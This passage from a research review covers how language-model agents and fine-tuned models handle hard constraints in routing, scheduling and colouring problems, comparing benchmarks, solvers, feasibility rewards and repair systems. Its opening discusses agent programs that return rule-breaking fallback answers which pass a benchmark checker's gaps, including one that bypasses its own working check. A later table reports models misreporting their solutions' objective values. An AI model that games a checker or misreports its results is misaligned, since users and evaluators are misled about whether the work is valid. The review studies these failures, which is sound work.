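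These answers have the right format and permitted values, and the feedback during revision didn't test the problem's own rules, so they could pass. A check for overlaps would have caught the stacked squares.

This is the closest these studies come to showing a program that exploits a gap in a checker, but it doesn't show intent, since programmers often add a fallback so that a program returns something instead of crashing. Evidence of deliberate exploitation would have to show that the model had information about which rules the feedback skipped and used it to write the program. A simple test would be to tell the model that the feedback covers every rule and see whether the fallbacks disappear.

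The comment in DeepSeek's code is evidence that the agent didn't misread the problem. A program that correctly rejects 20 attempts contains a working check for the constraint, but the final answer bypasses that check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs more often returned nothing when their attempts failed.

The objective-value test also misses some errors, and 450 programs with missing rules passed it. Their scores were no better than a correct program's would have been, so those cases look like plain omissions.

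### Stating a rule, spotting a violation and keeping the rule

Whether a broken constraint shows misunderstanding depends partly on what counts as understanding a rule. It could mean being able to restate the rule, to recognise a solution that breaks it, or to follow it while searching for a good solution. A model can be able to do one of these but not the next.

DeepSeek-R1 shows a gap between stating a constraint and keeping it. It named the underlying problem in 69 per cent of its responses to the inverted textbook versions, and often added that this was not the usual problem. It still solved only 38 per cent of the inverted graph colouring instances in text. In most of the other tests by Duchnowski and colleagues, telling models the name of the underlying problem didn't close the gap.

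The easiest way to test whether a language model recognizes a constraint is to have it write a checker. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) does this in a system that writes solver models. Some agents write the models, while others derive the constraints from the problem description and write checkers for them, without seeing any model. When a solution breaks a constraint, the checker returns a specific message, such as that two queens share a column. Checkers can also be wrong, so if most of them reject a solution, the modelling agent reads their code and decides whether to change its model or dismiss the rejection.

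Song and Cohen use the checkers to improve the models, but the same set-up could also test whether a model understands the rules. If a model's checker correctly rejects its own program's solution, the model can recognise the violation and the fault lies in the program. If the checker accepts an invalid solution, the model has probably misread the rule, or the description is misleading. Testing each checker on solutions that each break one rule, as in constraint injection, would show which rules it covers.

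For programs that call a solver, recognising a violation is nearly the same as keeping the rule, because the solver enforces every constraint in the code. A heuristic can check a rule correctly and still break it. For example, it may contain a perfect capacity check but never find a plan that passes, or it may move one more parcel after the check has run.

A model that answers in text can likewise follow simple rules but break those that link many decisions, as with the generator limits and power balances in the tests by Bernier and colleagues.

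CO-Bench measures only whether the final program's solutions follow the rules. Sun and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound if "understanding" means producing valid solutions, but their results can't show that the agents misread the problem descriptions. Misreading is plausibly part of the explanation, since the code audits found that even strong 2026 models leave out stated rules. To find out how much misreading contributed to the failures in CO-Bench, someone would have to ask the same agents to write a checker, then run it on the solutions that failed.

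## What turns invalid solutions into valid ones?

An agent can often correct its program once it learns which constraint the program broke. *HeuriGym* measured how much this helps on pickup and delivery with time windows, the problem with the most rejected solutions. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and varied the number of rounds and the number of development instances whose results went back to the agent.

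| Example instances | Rounds | Quality-Yield Index | Valid solutions out of 30, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.420 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 | 4 |

The last column follows from the formula for the Quality-Yield Index (QYI), which combines validity and cost. Quality can't exceed 1, so a QYI of Q requires a yield of at least Q / (2 − Q). In the benchmark's main results, the same model solved 9 of the 30 instances within ten rounds, counting every program it wrote. Its best single program therefore probably solved 8 or 9. Feedback roughly doubled the number of valid solutions, but more than two thirds of the instances still had none.

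Ten rounds without examples scored no better than a single round. The agent has only the problem description in the first round and receives example inputs and results from the second round on. Without examples, there were probably no results to send back, so the extra rounds gave the agent no new information.

### What a checker's message adds to a score

In the example with three planes, C has to land at least 8 minutes after A if A lands first, and C's window closes at minute 7. Landing A, B and C at minutes 0, 3 and 6 or at 0, 3 and 7 breaks the separation rule, and landing them at 0, 3 and 8 misses C's window. All three schedules score 0. The agent can't tell from that score alone whether the program broke the separation rule, missed a window or wrote its output in the wrong format. If the score is an average over several instances, the agent also can't tell which instance failed.

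For the first of these schedules, a message such as "A and C are 6 apart and need 8" identifies the rule, the two planes and the shortfall. *HeuriGym* also returns the input file, so the agent can work through the case by hand and find that B landed between A and C. The message still doesn't identify the faulty line of code, and different errors can produce it.

*HeuriGym* also tested three evolutionary frameworks: EoH and ReEvo, which were among the agents in CO-Bench, and HSEvo, a related method. Each used Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten iterations and a population of ten, and generated hundreds of programs.

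| Method | Instances with a valid solution, out of 218 | Share, % | QYI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback loop | 142 | 65.1 | 0.62 |
| HSEvo | 109 | 50.0 | 0.45 |
| EoH | 108 | 49.5 | 0.45 |
| ReEvo | 104 | 47.7 | 0.45 |

The benchmark's team give two main reasons. The frameworks don't pass on error messages and checker results or carry the conversation over from one iteration to the next. As a result, the frameworks kept patching the same flawed first program. Their designers also built them for functions of under 20 lines, whereas these problems typically need more than 300. A larger population might have helped, but the extra programs didn't fit in the model's input.

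Nobody reran the frameworks with the checker's messages added, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The CO-Bench results fit the first explanation. Its agents worked from an evaluation score, and EoH, ReEvo and the plain method of revising the best program each produced valid programs for 20 problems.

### Why the checker has to be independent

ConstraintBench gives a reason not to rely on an agent to check its own solutions. The models it tested gave an objective value for each solution, and Tso and colleagues recalculated that value from the decisions in the solution.

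| Model | Median error, % | Largest error, % | Tasks with a wrong value, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8 | 104.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 13.7 | 128.9 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6 | 125.9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4 | 107.0 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 3.8 | 129.3 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.9 | 9,999,900 | 34 |

All six models misreported the value on at least a tenth of the tasks. Some errors were a matter of units, as when Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the return on a portfolio as 105.7 instead of 0.1057. Others were more serious. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro found a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. An agent that uses such figures to decide whether to keep searching could discard the better of its solutions.

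These errors are in the cost of a route and don't make it invalid. But adding up a van's load takes much the same arithmetic, so a model that makes these errors could also miscalculate a load and accept an overloaded van.

Recalculating the numbers won't reveal a misreading of the problem if the check is based on the same misreading. An agent's own checks may have this flaw, and checks written by people can too. ConstraintBench's checker uses the same mathematical formulation as the Gurobi model that produced the reference solutions, so it would accept those solutions even if the formulation didn't match the problem text given to the language models. The disputed task durations may be an example.

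### Handing the constraints to a solver

A solver can rule out violations during the search, rather than leaving them to be found afterwards. Tso and colleagues say that writing a formal model and running a solver is more reliable than answering directly for most practical purposes. Violations can still come from the formal model, because language models often omit stated rules from it, as the code audits in the previous section found.

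A solver can also run out of time on a correct formal model. Wang and colleagues, studying minor-embedding for quantum computers, had a language model write the formal model and the code for the Gurobi solver. With 60 seconds per instance, Gurobi found a valid solution for 54.6 per cent of the solvable instances and proved that no solution existed for only 17.2 per cent of the impossible ones. The average run took 47 seconds, so the time limit probably caused many of the failures. In a mode that looks only for feasible solutions, Gurobi succeeded on 72.8 per cent of the solvable instances within 30 seconds, but this mode can't prove that an instance is impossible.

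A user is usually better off with no plan than with an invalid plan that looks fine. But neither gets the parcels delivered, so other researchers have tried to make the language model's own answers valid.

### Training with rewards for feasibility

In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), Jiang, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer directly. For each of seven problems, the model learned to imitate solutions that specialised solvers had produced for 500,000 instances.

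After this stage the model often broke constraints, but usually not by much. Among its invalid answers, routes with a distance limit were 2.8 per cent too long on average, and overloaded vans carried 5.2 per cent too much. The solvers' solutions often come close to the limits, and a model that imitates them without checking can easily go slightly over. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour over-greedy.

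The second stage used reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 further instances per problem. The model writes several answers to one instance, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An unreadable answer scores 0. A readable answer x scores

w_0 + w_1 · c_1(x) + … + w_m · c_m(x) + a / (1 + gap)

where c_i(x) is 1 if x satisfies constraint i and 0 otherwise, the w's and a are fixed weights, and the gap is a fraction rather than a percentage. Unlike the score in CO-Bench, this reward gives partial credit for each constraint.

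The delivery example from the first section shows why the weights matter. The invalid 44 km plan has a gap of −0.12 relative to the best valid plan, which is 50 km, so its last term is a / 0.88, or 1.14a, while the valid plan's is a. The valid plan has the higher reward only if the weight on the capacity rule is more than 0.14a. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the cost part of the reward as 0 for an infeasible solution, which would remove the problem.

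The table gives the share of valid answers on 100 test instances per problem, with the average optimality gap of the valid answers in brackets. In the last column, the model writes eight answers and a checker picks the best valid one.

| Problem | After imitation, % | After rewards, % | Best of eight, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | 54 (2.3) | 92 (4.3) | 100 (1.9) |
| Vehicle routing with capacity limits | 59 (6.0) | 80 (8.3) | 100 (4.5) |
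| Maximum independent set | 80 (1.7) | 83 (1.3) | 94 (1.0) |
| Travelling salesman | 89 (2.3) | 91 (2.3) | 100 (1.1) |
| Minimum vertex cover | 98 (2.4) | 98 (2.4) | 100 (1.3) |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100 (2.2) | 100 (2.1) | 100 (1.0) |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100 (11.0) | 100 (10.9) | 100 (8.2) |

In orienteering, a traveller collects as much prize value as possible without exceeding a distance limit. A maximum independent set is the largest group of points in a network in which no two are connected. A minimum vertex cover is the smallest group of points that includes at least one end of every connection.

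The rewards helped most where the model had slightly exceeded a limit, and there the average gap also rose. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the instances the model now solves for the first time. If its gaps on the other instances stayed the same, the newly solved ones would have an average gap of about 7 per cent in orienteering and 15 per cent in vehicle routing. The model also stayed further below the limits. In orienteering, the average unused distance rose from 31.7 to 194.7 units, which leaves prizes uncollected.

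When the model wrote eight answers per instance, it produced at least one valid answer for 100 per cent of instances in six of the seven problems. In the seventh, maximum independent set, all eight answers were invalid on 6 out of 100 instances. If each answer had an independent 83 per cent chance of being valid, this would happen on fewer than one instance in a million, so the model must have repeated its errors on certain instances.

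### Repairing what the model writes

Training makes valid answers more likely but can't guarantee them. In *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee with FALCON, a system released that February. It uses the same base model and the same seven problems, and adds an output grammar, a repair step and adaptive sampling.

FALCON's grammar controls the format of the answer. A language model scores every possible token before choosing the next one. FALCON tracks which tokens could come next in a well-formed answer and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. For vehicle routing, the answer has to be a list of routes followed by an objective value, and each route is a list of customer numbers. The grammar for each instance allows only the numbers of real customers, so a model couldn't invent a name like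 the "b2-1" that ConstraintBench rejected.

A well-formed answer can still overload a van, visit a customer twice or leave one out. The grammar also sets no limit on list length, so the format guarantee holds only for answers that finish. The repair step handles the constraints with a different procedure for each problem. The table also gives FALCON's average optimality gaps.

| Problem | Repair | Gap with one answer, % | Gap with adaptive sampling, % |
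|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | delete repeated cities, insert missing ones where they add least distance | 1.89 | 0.92 |
| Vehicle routing | insert missing customers, split overloaded routes | 5.37 | 3.52 |
| Orienteering | drop the stops with the lowest prize for the distance they add | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Maximum independent set | for each connected pair, remove the point with more conflicts | 1.18 | 0.84 |
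| Minimum vertex cover | for each uncovered connection, add the end that covers more | 1.85 | 1.08 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | delete repeated jobs, insert missing ones where they delay the finish least | 1.76 | 0.86 |
| Job-shop scheduling | complete each machine's list of jobs, then reorder it to respect the order of operations | 9.23 | 6.98 |

All of FALCON's answers were valid, even with one answer per instance. The general-purpose models in the comparison did far worse, but they date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, for example, gave valid routes for 15 per cent of the vehicle routing instances. The closer competitor is the model by Jiang and colleagues, which had already reached 100 per cent validity on six problems with eight answers per instance.

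Adaptive sampling affects only the cost, because FALCON can repair any answer. It draws at least 8 answers and at most 64. After n answers, it counts the k that match the best one so far and stops once

(k + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.85.

If the first eight answers are identical, the left side is 0.9 and sampling stops. If one of them differs from the best, the left side is 0.8 and sampling continues. The rule measures agreement, not quality, so sampling also stops early when a model keeps repeating a mediocre answer.

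The adaptive rule drew 26.7 answers on average instead of a fixed 64, and the average gap rose only from 2.18 to 2.23 per cent. The reported time savings are less reliable, because Liu and colleagues give an average of 20.3 seconds per instance in this test but 6.3 seconds in their main comparison. They also say that the rule uses 40 per cent fewer answers than a fixed eight, which is impossible because the rule always draws at least eight.

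### What repair costs

Without the repair step, FALCON gave valid answers for 94 per cent of the travelling salesman instances and 85 per cent of the vehicle routing instances. Adding the step raised both to 100 per cent, while the average gap rose from 0.89 to 0.92 per cent for travelling salesman and from 3.41 to 3.52 per cent for vehicle routing. If the answers that were already valid stayed the same, the repaired ones had average gaps of about 1.4 and 4.1 per cent, not much worse than the rest.

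Repair probably worsens solutions this little because the trained model rarely violates a constraint by much. The example of the shop with two vans shows how much worse repair can make a plan. Suppose the model proposes the invalid plan of 44 km, with A and B in one van (11 parcels, one too many) and C and D in the other. FALCON's procedure cuts an overloaded route in two where the extra trip through the depot adds the least distance. Here it can only cut between A and B. The van then returns to the shop between the two stops instead of driving the 2 km from A to B, which adds 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 km. The repaired plan is 62 km long, 24 per cent longer than the best valid one.

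Liu and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Let v(x) be the amount by which an answer x breaks its constraints. If the repair changes x by at most α · v(x), and the objective changes by at most L for each unit of change in the solution, then

objective after repair ≤ objective before repair + L · α · v(x).

In the shop, v(x) is one parcel, so L · α must be at least 18 km per parcel. If the customers lived 100 km away, the same split would add 198 km. The bound is therefore informative only if the constants are small for the instances being solved.

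### What the guarantee covers

Another fault makes the repaired plan invalid for the shop. The plan needs three vans, but the shop has only two, and each makes at most one round trip. The plan is valid in FALCON's version of vehicle routing, which doesn't limit the number of routes.

The proof of 100 per cent feasibility can't detect a constraint that was encoded incorrectly. Liu and colleagues define a repair operator as a procedure that turns every possible answer into one that satisfies all the constraints. Every repaired answer is therefore feasible by definition, however many the model writes. The hard part is showing that each of the seven procedures fits the definition, which is true only if someone has encoded every constraint correctly.

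The published repair procedure for vehicle routing removes repeated visits within a route, inserts missing customers and splits overloaded routes. But no step removes the duplicate when a customer appears on two different routes, which the paper's definition of the problem forbids. The first step has a more serious problem. Read literally, it calls the travelling salesman repair with the full list of customers, which would insert all of them into every route. The program used in the experiments presumably works differently, since Liu and colleagues report no invalid answers.

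The definition also excludes many problems. In each of the seven, a valid solution is easy to reach because the procedure can add a van, drop a stop or run the jobs in a fixed order. With time windows, a valid tour may be hard to find or may not exist. Savelsbergh proved in 1985 that deciding whether a valid tour exists is NP-complete. A fast repair operator would answer this for any instance, because one could repair an arbitrary tour and check whether the result is valid. Such an operator can therefore exist only if there is a fast method for every NP-complete problem.

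### When there is no valid solution

Every instance in ConstraintBench has a solution, but real requests can contradict each other. When they do, any plan a system returns will be invalid. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, to give a solution or declare that none exists. They used about 10,000 instances of each of two problems, minor-embedding and colouring a network with three colours. Roughly half of the instances had no solution.

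An exact solver labelled the instances, and for minor-embedding a quick test first removed some of the impossible ones. In this problem, each point of the problem's graph becomes a connected chain of circuit elements. Suppose every element has at most D connections. A chain of s elements then has at most sD connection ends, and holding the chain together uses up at least 2(s − 1) of them. That leaves at most

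s(D − 2) + 2

connections to the outside. If D is 6 and chains can have at most three elements, a point with 15 neighbours makes the instance impossible, because a chain can reach only 14.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on whether a solution exists. For solvable instances, it also shows how often the model's own solution was valid. The fine-tuned model wrote eight answers per instance.

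| Problem | Model | Correct verdict, impossible | Correct verdict, solvable | Valid solution, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor-embedding | GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 61.2 | 8.6 |
| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100 | 55.0 | 31.2 |
| | Fine-tuned Llama | 99.8 | 100 | 23.4 |
| Three colours | GPT-5.2 | 99.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| | Fine-tuned Llama | 81.9 | 95.8 | 6.8 |

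GPT-5.2 calls nearly every colouring instance impossible, which is the only reason it appears so good at recognising the impossible ones. The fine-tuned model is far more balanced, but when it correctly says an instance is solvable, the solution it gives is usually invalid. It seems to have learned to recognise solvable instances without learning to solve them. Its verdicts also depend on the kind of instance, and on minor-embedding instances unlike those in its training, it recognised only 75.6 per cent of the impossible ones.

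A "yes" with a valid solution is easy to verify, but the language model gives no evidence for a "no". A user who trusts a wrong "no" could give up on an order that the vans could have delivered. Gurobi identified far fewer of the impossible instances, but each time it proved that its formal model had no solution.

Wang and colleagues then repaired invalid solutions with Feasibility Jump, the local search described earlier. Starting from eight of the fine-tuned model's answers, it found valid solutions for 91.4 per cent of the solvable minor-embedding instances within 30 seconds, compared with 87.3 per cent from one answer and 87.2 per cent from random starting points. Most of the success therefore comes from the search and the constraints that people wrote for it. For colouring, the eight answers helped more with speed, cutting the average time from 2.1 to 1.0 seconds.

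A user with an impossible request also needs to know what to change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, treat the violation as a second objective beside the cost. A search then looks for the plans that no other plan beats on both. Suppose each of the shop's vans holds only 8 parcels. The two vans can't carry 18 parcels between them, and three plans remain as sensible compromises:

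| Plan | Distance | Parcels over the limit | What would make it valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One van visits everyone | 29 km | 10 | a van with room for 18 |
| A, B / C, D | 44 km | 3 | a van with room for 11 |
| A, C / B, D | 50 km | 2 | a van with room for 10 |

The plan with A and D in one van and B and C in the other is eliminated because it is 54 km long and 2 parcels over the limit. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model writes both the program that measures the violations and the program that turns each plan into a suggestion. The user then decides which limit to relax.

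### Who supplies the constraints

All of these methods need a correct statement of the constraints. They differ in who writes it and in what happens if a rule is missing.

| Method | Who encodes the constraints | If a rule is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a checker | The benchmark's builders write the checker, and the agent writes its own version into the program | The agent gets no message about violations of that rule, and only its own reading of the description can prevent them |
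| Formal model and solver | The language model, in the systems discussed here | The solver ignores the rule and may report an invalid plan as optimal |
| Rewards for feasibility | People write the tests behind the reward, and the example solutions come from specialised solvers | The examples may still teach the rule, but the rewards can favour cheaper answers that break it |
| FALCON | People write a grammar and a repair procedure for each problem | The repair leaves violations in place, or creates them, as with the third van |
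| Fine-tuning on impossible instances | People write the formal model that labels the instances and guides the repair | The training data can label an impossible instance as solvable |
| Diagnosis of conflicting requests | The language model, from the user's description | The suggestions never mention the rule, so a plan that follows them can still be invalid |

If the final checker has the same omission, it also counts the invalid solutions as valid, and the reported feasibility rate goes up. A rate of 100 per cent therefore means only that the solutions passed the checker's tests.

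A missing rule does the most harm when the method searches hard for a low objective value, because the solutions with the lowest values often break that rule. In the three-plane example, dropping one separation requirement lowers the best objective value from 9 to 0, so a good optimiser would break that requirement every time, while a weak heuristic might happen to satisfy it.

More feedback or more samples can't reveal that a rule has no check. Constraint injection, the test from the previous section that breaks one rule at a time, could reveal this in repair procedures and reward programs as well as in solver code. A single plan with the same customer on two routes would expose the gap in FALCON's published vehicle routing repair.
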